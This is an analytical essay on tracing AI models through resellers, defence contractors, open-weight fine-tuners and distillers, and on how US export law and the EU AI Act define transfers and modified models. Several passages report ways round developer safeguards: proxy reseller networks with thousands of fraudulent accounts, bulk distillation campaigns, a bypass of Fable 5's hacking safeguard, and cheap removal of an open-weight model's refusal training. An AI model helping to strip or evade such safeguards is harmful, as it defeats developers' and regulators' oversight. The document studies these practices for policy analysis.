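# Tracing AI model capabilities through resellers, contractors and fine-tuners

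## How AI capabilities pass from one party to another

Tracing an AI model means finding out, after its developer has supplied it to others, what the model came from, who uses it and what they use it for. This is hard because there are usually intermediaries between the developer and some of the final users. Cloud providers sell access to the model, resellers sell that access again, contractors build the model into systems for their own clients, and other companies train it further and sell the result. Rivals can also train their own models on its answers.

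A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer runs the model over very large amounts of text, compares its output with the intended output, and adjusts the weights slightly each time. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run, copy and alter the model. A company with the weights on its own servers can keep using the model long after its relationship with the developer has broken down.

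Most customers never receive that file. They have hosted access, which means the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's machines, and the customer sends a request (a prompt) over the network and receives an output. A law firm that pastes a contract into a chatbot and gets a summary is using hosted access. Because every request passes through the supplier's machines, the supplier can record it in a usage log, refuse it, or close the account. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. A student can run an open-weight model on a rented server without opening an account with its developer.

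New models often start from old ones. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a new purpose. For example, a hospital group might train an open-weight model on its own discharge letters so that it writes them in the house style. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, which doesn't require the other model's weights. A developer might have its large model answer a million questions and then train a small, cheap model on the answers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but objects to rivals distilling its models without permission. A derived model is one made by fine-tuning, distillation, merging (combining the weights of several models) or compression (shrinking the weights so that they run on cheaper machines). Its lineage is the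 chain of models it came from.

### One model, four routes

Suppose a developer has trained a model, M. The table shows four routes M can take and the usual position on each. The developer has published M's weights only in the third route.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the usage logs | Who knows the final user's name | What the developer can still switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, cloud provider, reseller, user | Developer and cloud provider | Cloud provider; reseller, for the requests it relays | Reseller, if anyone | M on that cloud, for all customers; single accounts only with the cloud provider's help |
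| Developer, defence contractor, government user | Developer and whoever runs the machines | Whoever runs the machines | Contractor and government | A hosted service; future versions, if the government has its own copy |
| Open weights, fine-tuner, renamed product | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the product | Whoever sells the product | Nothing |
| Outputs, rival's training, rival's model | Developer holds M's; rival holds the new model's | Developer or cloud provider during collection; rival afterwards | Rival | The accounts that collect outputs |

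### Through a cloud provider and a reseller

On the first route, the developer places a copy of M with a cloud provider, which sells access under its own contracts. A well-documented example is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from many developers. The customer opens an account with AWS and pays AWS, so AWS has the customer's name.

Who holds a customer's requests depends on where the customer bought access, and the arrangement changed during 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began in June to require that prompts and outputs for its most capable models be stored for 30 days on every platform that offers them, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. For instance, someone trying to break a model's safeguards may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt,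 and each looks like an isolated oddity until an analyst sees them together. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), the only setting that Bedrock then accepted for Claude Fable 5 sent prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* page still lists that setting but says it no longer has any effect. AWS now keeps the content for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic does not receive it. When a customer buys the same model directly from Anthropic, Anthropic holds the logs.

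How much traffic is available to review also depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5, only the traffic that automatic classifiers flag for most OpenAI models, and none for Claude Opus 4.8. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing, and it may suspend a customer who does not reply. It holds account holders responsible for what their users do.

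A reseller is an account holder, so AWS's email goes to the reseller. Many resellers are ordinary businesses, such as a firm that builds M into appointment software for dentists. Others exist to get around a ban. Anthropic and OpenAI do not allow Claude and ChatGPT to be used in China, but *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) reports that about six tenants of one Beijing office building sell access to them. These resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan, and relay each customer's request through accounts they hold abroad. The supplier sees a foreign account, while the reseller has the customer's payment details and can read every request it relays. Closing a reseller's account cuts off all its customers at once, but perhaps not for long, because a reseller may have many other accounts. Anthropic found one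 reseller of this kind, known as a proxy network, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

An intermediary can hide which model is answering a user's requests, as well as hiding the user's identity from the model's supplier. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, quietly sent some requests from customers of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

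### Through a defence contractor

A defence contractor might build M into a system for a ministry, such as one that summarises maintenance reports for a fleet of aircraft. Few such contracts are public, so reasoning from the technical set-up is safer than generalising about what ministries do.

Who holds M's weights and logs, and whether the developer can cut off access, depends mostly on where M runs. If the contractor reaches M through a commercial cloud, the cloud provider holds the weights and logs, much as it does for any other business customer, and the developer can end the service. If M runs on a government network with no outside connection, that network holds a copy of the weights, and the logs never leave it. The developer cannot withdraw that copy, but if it learns of a breach of contract, it can refuse to deliver the next version or go to court.

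The parties are easy to identify in this case. The contractor has a contract with the ministry, and the developer will probably know at least who the contractor is and roughly what it said it wanted M for. But the developer can't independently see how M is used after that. If the ministry moves M from maintenance reports to intelligence work, the developer finds out only if the contractor or the ministry tells it, and secrecy rules may forbid both from doing so.

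### Through open weights and a renamed product

If the developer publishes M's weights, a start-up can download them, fine-tune M on insurance claims, rename the result and sell it to insurers. The start-up or its cloud provider holds the weights and logs, and the start-up has the customer list. M's developer has at most a count of downloads. It may have a legal remedy if the start-up breaks the licence, but it can't shut the model off.

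In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation into US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, whose coding model Composer 2 is the best-known case of a product developed from a Chinese open-weight model. The committees concluded that such models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. They wrote that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any disclosure of its origin. The committees are arguing for a policy against Chinese models, which may color their account of the danger, but American open-weight models would be hard to track for the same reason.

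The developer's safeguards, the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, may also disappear when the model passes from one party to another. The committees estimated that removing them from a recent open-weight model by the Chinese developer Zhipu would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

### Through outputs that a rival collects

On the last route, M's weights stay with the developer. A rival opens accounts, or buys access from a proxy service, then sends M prompts in bulk and stores the answers. It can train its own model directly on the answers, or use M to write tasks for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores.

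Distillation can happen on a very large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Exame, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and said the aim was to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind its claims. But three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) made a similar accusation two days before the September report. Their joint advisory named six Chinese companies and said they had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from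 American models. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies too described distillation itself as legitimate.

The developer is in a fairly strong position on this route while the rival is still collecting answers. The developer or its cloud provider has the logs, and the developer can close accounts, although the names on them may be false. Anthropic says that it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Once the rival has the answers, closing accounts limits only further collection. The rival's model has its own weights, which M's developer has never held, and the rival keeps that model's logs and customer names. If the rival publishes the weights, others can fine-tune the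 model or release it under new names, and those versions are two steps away from M.

### The vocabulary of export control

Onward transfer occurs when the first recipient of a model, or of access to it, passes it to someone else. Most of it is lawful and expected, as when a contractor delivers a system to a ministry. Diversion is onward transfer to a user or a use that the supplier or the licensing state did not allow. From the American developers' standpoint, the Beijing resellers' trade is diversion. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, gives the word much the same meaning. A rule from BIS (2008) concerns shipments that carry an unacceptable risk of being "diverted to" weapons proliferation.

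BIS defines the end user as the person abroad who receives an item and ultimately uses it. Santa Clara University's compilation of export terms excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries, and defines end use as a detailed description of how the recipient intends to use the goods. These definitions fit physical goods better than AI models. If a bank in Lisbon puts M on its website, either the bank or the person typing could be the end user under these definitions. BIS's term for a middleman, "intermediate consignee", also fits poorly because it means an agent who takes possession of goods in order to deliver them, while a reseller of hosted access never possesses M and a fine-tuner delivers something different from what it received.

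Two further terms describe movements after the first export. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as the shipment or transmission of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The term also covers releasing controlled technology or source code to a national of a third country, which BIS calls a deemed reexport. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country.

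This paragraph assumes that the rules control M's weights, which is a separate legal question. A Norwegian contractor that sends the file to a partner in Chile has reexported it. If one Norwegian ministry gives the file to another, that is an in-country transfer. It is also an in-country transfer if a ministry that acquired M for translation decides to use it for choosing targets, even though the file has not moved and nobody new has handled it. The change of use matters because, as BIS tells exporters, the user or the use can make a licence necessary even when the destination alone would not.

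### What tracing tries to establish

Tracing a model involves finding out what it came from, who is using it and what they use it for. Each question requires different evidence. Evidence of a model's origin comes from the model itself or its maker's records, while identifying the user depends on accounts, payments and network data. Finding out what the model is used for requires reading the logs or relying on the user's reports or an inspector's findings. A developer can therefore be certain that a product contains a particular model without knowing who the product's customers are.

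States and developers ask these questions for different reasons, and they need different degrees of proof. An intelligence service that suspects a hostile army of using M may act on a probable answer. A licensing authority that wants to punish a diversion has to show that a controlled item reached a forbidden user or was put to a forbidden use. A developer closing an account needs only evidence that the customer broke its terms.

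Distillation can cost a developer sales while doing the state very little harm, as when a cheap foreign copy writes advertising slogans. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines export controls, which would make its commercial loss a security loss too, and for some rivals that may well be right. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, treats the dispute partly as a question for investors about how well the company can defend its lead, with the tools available to Washington, when it sells shares to the public.

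Liability can even make a developer prefer not to know what its customers are doing. BIS applies special restrictions to dealings with people who the exporter knows, or has reason to know, are involved in weapons proliferation. A developer that reads its customers' logs may learn things that oblige it to act, though the "reason to know" standard limits the protection it gets from not looking. Customers also have reasons to keep suppliers from reading their logs. Until the end of 2026, AWS lets some eligible customers use even Claude Fable 5 with no storage of their requests. A defence ministry might well insist on the same for its own use of M, while wanting the developer to keep full records on everyone else.

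## What counts as transferring a model: weights, access and outputs

The Norwegian contractor in the last example reexports M only if the export rules control M's weights. The law could treat the weights, hosted access to the model, or its outputs as what is transferred, and the choice affects what a supplier has to trace. A developer responsible for weights needs to know where a handful of copies are, while one responsible for access needs to know who all its users are. If the law covers outputs, somebody has to judge the content of the answers. The US government has tried controlling weights and then access, and by the end of November 2026 it had dropped both controls.

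### Weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added the weights of advanced AI models to its list of controlled items under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The E marks them as technology rather than equipment or software, which matters for the argument about access below. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a summary of the rule by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 4E091 covered closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Running without pause, 10,000 chips that each did 10^15 operations a second would take just under four months to reach that threshold. BIS considered training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, and Gibson Dunn expected the agency to raise the threshold over time.

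BIS left published weights out of the control, since its regulations generally do not apply to published technology and software. It also left out closed models weaker than the most powerful open-weight model. A licence requirement for those would have achieved little, because a foreign buyer who couldn't get the closed model could download a better one. A closed American model would therefore have dropped out of the control if anyone, including a Chinese developer, had released weights that outperformed it, however much computation had gone into training it.

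For the remaining models, exporters needed a licence to send the weights to any country. Gibson Dunn explains that BIS worried that copies could be sent anywhere in the world instantly and that Chinese companies might buy through foreign subsidiaries. Exceptions removed most of the burden for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories. These companies could even store weights in most other countries if the facility met BIS's security standards.

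BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also covered models that foreign companies made abroad. If a developer in another country trained a model above the threshold on chips under US control, the weights came under US control too, as did any copy fine-tuned or compressed abroad. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would hear of this claim or accept it. To enforce it, BIS would also have had to find out which chips a foreign developer had used, and there is no obvious way to tell that from the finished weights.

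BIS did not try to control access. In its guidelines for approved foreign data centres, it stated that operators could offer access to models through an application programming interface (API), the usual channel for hosted access, and that it would prohibit this only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. BIS was concerned that someone might use an API to steal the weights, so operators had to work out the rate at which each interface needed to send data and cap it there. If that rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte weights file, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, which a busy chatbot service can easily reach by sending text.

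None of this had much practical effect. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply. On 13 May it announced that it planned to rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although some later accounts treat the announcement as its end. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, later found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress.

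Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS finally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026. The removal was a small part of a rule mainly about computing chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that BIS also gave up its claim over models that foreign developers train on US-controlled chips.

Export law probably still covers the weights of closed models. BIS can require a licence for any item under its regulations, whether or not the item is on its control list, when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to certain users, such as the military intelligence services of China and Russia. Published weights remain outside the regulations, so a developer breaks no export rule by publishing a model that a foreign army can download. BIS wrote into its data-centre guidelines that nothing in them should prevent "intentional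 publication" of weights. The word "intentional" suggests that a thief could not have freed a model from control by leaking it. The Trump administration seems equally reluctant to restrict publication. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the government finalised a voluntary framework for reviewing new models in 2026 without releasing the text, and the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

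### Access: the letters of June 2026

Thirteen months after it declined to enforce 4E091, the administration imposed a much broader control on two models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against use in hacking. The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

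In a letter reported by Bloomberg and carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including deemed exports. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials had told Anthropic that users could bypass the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

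Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind BIS's regulations, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is section 744.22 of the regulations, which lets BIS tell a company privately that a particular export needs a licence because the item might end up with military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment,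 to require licences for specific customers. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, applied to every foreign national anywhere in the world.

BIS's definition of a foreign national leaves out US citizens and lawful permanent residents. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic with a green card could therefore keep using Fable 5, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, and it switched off both models for everyone. A supplier of hosted access may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but it has normally had no reason to ask about citizenship. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect this information. HSF Kramer presumes it did so to comply with the letter.

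Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, two weeks after the first letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", and he had concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place. Organisations on a list attached to the letter no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as Reddie (2026) notes, but it did not cover Fable 5. For four days, some foreign nationals could use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while nobody could use Fable 5, which Anthropic believed it had made safe enough for the public.

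On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to act. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, according to S&P Global (2026).

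### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick's order depended on the idea that a foreign national who uses a hosted model receives an export. Neither he nor BIS had treated access that way before, and he appears to have assumed this without argument. The reasoning below is a reconstruction based on the provisions he cited and the arguments that lawyers expected Commerce to make.

1. A model such as Fable 5 is technology that export law can control.
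2. Giving someone hosted access to the model releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States.
4. The risk that hostile military intelligence services will get the model justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person.

Conclusion: Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

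A model fairly easily counts as technology if "model" means the weights, which BIS had already put in the technology part of its list. But the statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not identify what that was. BIS's regulations do include the word "models" in their definition, but they have done so since at least 1996, long before anyone had a model like Fable 5 in mind. Commerce's power over emerging technologies may get around this difficulty, since it is meant to let the department act on things not yet on the list. Rozenshtein calls the legal authority for the order plausible.

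Most of the objections concern the claim that access releases the model. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points to a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access isn't one either. BIS also said in advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick wrote his letter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

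Commerce could reply that a model is unlike a rented server. A cloud customer in 2009 brought its own program and data and paid for machine time, whereas a user of Fable 5 pays in large part for what the model has learned. Distillation strengthens this reply, since one might say that access transfers the model a little at a time.

Harvard Law Review answers this by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and convert it into object code that computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work back from object code to source code with a lot of effort. BIS nevertheless excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export, so sharing object code evidently doesn't count as releasing the source just because someone could laboriously extract it. I think this comparison is persuasive for ordinary users, because a law firm that asks for a thousand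 summaries does not end up with anything resembling Fable 5. It is less persuasive for a company that runs millions of exchanges to train a competing model, but Lutnick's order also applied to users like the law firm.

Congress has also behaved as if BIS lacked this power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, and BIS argued for its passage. According to WilmerHale, the bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and it lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A pending bill is weak evidence about what an existing statute means, since legislators sometimes write a power down only to remove doubt, but BIS's support is harder to explain if it already thought it had the power.

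Even if access did release the model, Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exception for published software, because it had offered Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic had published only a service, but if using a model amounts to receiving it, a model that the whole public can use resembles a published one. Commerce's best answer is probably that Anthropic, unlike a software publisher, restricts who may use its models and for what.

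The claim about foreign persons inside the United States depends on how a model is classified, because a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. If Fable 5 is a program that runs on Anthropic's servers, it is closer to object code, and showing it to a foreign national in Chicago would not be a deemed export. For a user abroad, Commerce could rely on the ordinary meaning of an export, which is sending an item out of the country. The objection, as War on the Rocks summarises it, is that the software never leaves the United States.

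Section 744.22 also seems a poor basis for a worldwide order, because it concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about those users, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement that ignores country and end use. Resellers are the best argument for such breadth, because a ban on Chinese users alone would miss the customers of a Beijing reseller that buys access through an account in a friendly country. But the reseller could just as well use an account in an American's name, which an order covering foreign nationals would also miss.

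No court seems likely to settle the matter soon. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving no order in force to strike down, and courts often dismiss such cases as moot.

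The government might have a stronger case under the separate statute that the Treasury uses for sanctions on Russia. Those sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so the Treasury doesn't have to show that anything left the country. However, the statute bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable 5 and its outputs qualify. BIS has meanwhile found a way to regulate remote use through chip exports. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Because chips are physically shipped, BIS can attach conditions to them without first showing that computing power is an export.

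### Outputs

A model's answer can itself be controlled technology. If an engineer needs a licence to email a foreign client the production method for a listed missile component, it would be odd to exempt the same text because M wrote it. Rozenshtein has suggested that individual outputs could be treated this way, and the theory avoids the dispute about release because the user plainly receives the answer. But it does not support a ban on access. As Harvard Law Review points out, the outputs do not exist until somebody asks for them, and Lutnick did not say which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone make.

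Distillation fits this theory badly. A rival can collect training data such as solutions to programming exercises or worked answers to mathematics problems, which individually reveal nothing about any listed item. They are useful because a model can learn from a large set of them. While 4E091 was on the list, a prosecutor might have argued that the set was information for developing a listed item, namely the weights of a powerful new model. Even then, the prosecutor would have had to show that the information was "required" for that purpose, and a defendant could have replied that developers routinely train powerful models without M's answers. Since November 2026 those weights have no longer been a listed item, so the argument is no longer available.

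Export law therefore probably doesn't reach most distillation. A developer can still enforce its terms of service against a rival that breaches them to collect answers, and using false names on accounts may amount to fraud. Because these remedies concern how the rival got the answers, they do little about a third party who later buys the finished model in good faith. H.R. 8283, a House bill, deals with extraction from American models. Legislation on that subject could make collecting the answers unlawful without having to settle whether an answer is technology.

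### Five hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to situations that the developer of a closed model M could easily face. Each entry shows whether M, or part of it, has gone to a foreign party.

| Case | If weights are the item | If access is the item | If outputs are the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer in the developer's US office | Yes, if the engineer can read or copy the weights | Yes | Only if an answer contains controlled information |
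| Foreign user of a model on US servers | No | Yes | Only if an answer contains controlled information |
| Weights copied to the developer's data centre abroad | Yes | Not until a foreign person uses that copy | No |
| Small fine-tuning add-on sent abroad | Unclear | No | No |
| Student model trained on M's answers abroad | No | The collection was a transfer; the student model is not | Yes, if the law counts the answers as a set |

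Suppose the engineer is a Canadian on a work visa in San Francisco. If her job involves handling M's weights, even critics of Lutnick's letter accept that she probably receives a release of technology. If she only uses M as a chatbot, she is in the same position as a customer. If she then flies home to Toronto and keeps working over a remote connection, the weights stay in California, but if she copies them to her laptop there, she has exported them in the ordinary sense. The developer can distinguish these situations from its file-access logs, if it keeps them, but not from her passport alone.

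A user may count as foreign because of location or citizenship. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic described the June order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, wherever they were. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that it covered exports to all destinations as well as to all foreign nationals. An American tourist in Lisbon could have kept using Fable 5 under Anthropic's description, but perhaps not under Reuters'. To comply, a supplier would need to know each user's location and citizenship, and an internet address is only a rough guide to location and no guide to citizenship.

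When a developer copies M's weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt, this is an export even if no German ever uses the machine. Under the January 2025 rule, an American company could have made this transfer without a licence, and BIS's guidelines for approved data centres would not have stopped it from selling access to the Frankfurt copy. A control on weights therefore covers a transfer within one company, which may be harmless, but not the customers who later use the copy. The transfer does add security risks, because thieves have another place to steal the weights from and the German authorities could seize the machines.

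Fine-tuners often leave a model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on, a set of extra numbers loaded alongside the original weights. In a common method called LoRA, the fine-tuner takes a block of, say, 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, and trains two thin blocks of 4,096 by 16, which are multiplied together to produce a correction to the large block. The thin blocks contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 percent of the original, and are useless without the original model. BIS's language about fine-tuned copies in the 2025 rule fits the combined model better than the add-on alone. But a recipient who already has the original model gains as much from the add-on as from a full copy of the fine-tuned model, so a control that ignored add-ons would be easy to get around. Covering them would mean controlling small files, some of which might only make the model write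 in a hospital's house style.

The definitions differ most on the student model. Suppose a company in Singapore collects ten million of M's answers and trains a new model on them. M's weights have not moved, and the student has weights of its own. Under the 2025 rule, BIS could have claimed jurisdiction over the student if its training had passed the threshold and used US-controlled chips, whether or not the training data came from M. If the law counted the answers as a transfer, lawmakers would have to decide how many answers are enough, since the law firm with its thousand summaries has also received outputs. M's developer could fairly easily check a quantity limit for any single account, but the Singapore company could spread its requests over thousands of accounts. A test of purpose would separate the two customers more fairly, but the developer would have to know what they did with the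 answers.

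## When a modified model is still the original, and what records show it

The Singapore company's student has its own weights, so most people would call it a new model. Other derived models are harder to classify. A fine-tuner may train M a little further or load an add-on beside it, and sell the result under a new name. A regulator looking for the company responsible for the product, or a ministry that wants to keep M out of its systems, has to decide whether the product is still M. Lawmakers have looked at either how much computing the change took or which model the product was derived from. They could also measure what the modified model can do.

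To compare these tests, suppose M's developer used 3×10^25 operations to train it, and a fine-tuner then used 10^22 more, about 0.03 percent of the original amount.

### Share of training compute

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, the company that develops a model capable of many different tasks and puts it on the European market under its own name. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, the number of operations used to train it.

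One third of M's compute is 10^25 operations, so the fine-tuner would have to use a thousand times more compute to become a provider. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk". A company could use 9×10^24 operations to modify M without becoming a provider, though this is 90 times the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as the usual threshold for a general-purpose model.

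The Commission's 2025 draft set a much lower threshold of around 3×10^21 operations, whatever the size of the original model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The fine-tuner in the example would have crossed it. The Commission says it wanted most developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy regulation.

Because the final threshold is relative, the same amount of compute can make a company the provider of one modified model but not of another. A company that uses 4×10^22 operations to modify a model trained with 10^23 becomes a provider, while a company that uses a hundred times as much to modify M does not. Presumably the share of compute is meant to approximate how much of the finished model is the modifier's own work. But modifiers often don't know how much compute the original took. Freshfields,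 a law firm, explains that a modifier who cannot estimate the figure should use a third of 10^25 as the threshold for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that cannot estimate M's training compute therefore faces a threshold one third as high as a company that knows the true figure.

Compute is also a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the figures behind the House committees' estimate for Zhipu's open-weight model, whose refusal rate fell from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent at an estimated cost of $4,400. If a rented chip costs $2.50 an hour and does 10^15 operations a second, that sum buys at most about 6×10^21 operations, fewer than the fine-tuner in the example used. Merging and compression take even less compute because they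 need almost no training, so a compute threshold will practically never apply to them.

Several companies can modify a model in turn. If one adds 30 percent of M's compute and sells the result to another, which adds another 30 percent, neither seems to cross the threshold, although the final model has been trained with 60 percent more compute than M. Repeated modification is not rare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, found that 7 percent of downloads went to models at least two rounds of modification away from the original.

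The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, explains that any later training by the original provider belongs to the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. This makes sense for deciding who is responsible, since the same company is responsible either way. But it means M's legal identity does not specify one set of weights, so a customer who bought M in March may be using quite different weights from one who bought it in September.

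The Commission uses compute as a proxy for what Freshfields describes as the underlying criterion, a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It assumes such a change once a modifier passes the one-third compute threshold. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission says it will still assess individual cases. It could perhaps pursue a fine-tuner whose small change made M much more dangerous, though the fine-tuner would point to the published threshold. The Commission began enforcing the providers' duties with fines on 2 August 2026, so whether a modifier counts as a provider now has financial consequences.

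A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and new training data. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that anyone who substantially modifies a systemic-risk model must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission. Because M is a systemic-risk model, a modifier of M goes from having no provider duties to nearly all of them when its training passes 10^25 operations.

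### Descent

Members of Congress have mostly wanted to keep Chinese models out of government, and for that purpose a model's origin matters more than who did most of the work on it. Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 already excludes systems from DeepSeek and High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further.

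Section 1651 of that bill would require the Defense Department to forbid the purchase, deployment or use of models from ten Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Baidu, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, 01.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, the section also restricts "derivative models", whose weights, parameters or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted system. Fine-tuning, distillation, compression and merging all count as derivation. This is meant to stop vendors from avoiding the ban by renaming or lightly modifying a Chinese model. The provision had not become law by mid-October 2026.

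The European and American tests both treat the fine-tuner's product in the example as still M. Because the fine-tuner changed so little, it avoids a provider's duties in Europe, but the Pentagon could not buy its product if M came from one of the ten developers. After a heavier change, such as training M with a further 2×10^25 operations, a company would have a new model in Europe, while the Pentagon might still call it a derivative.

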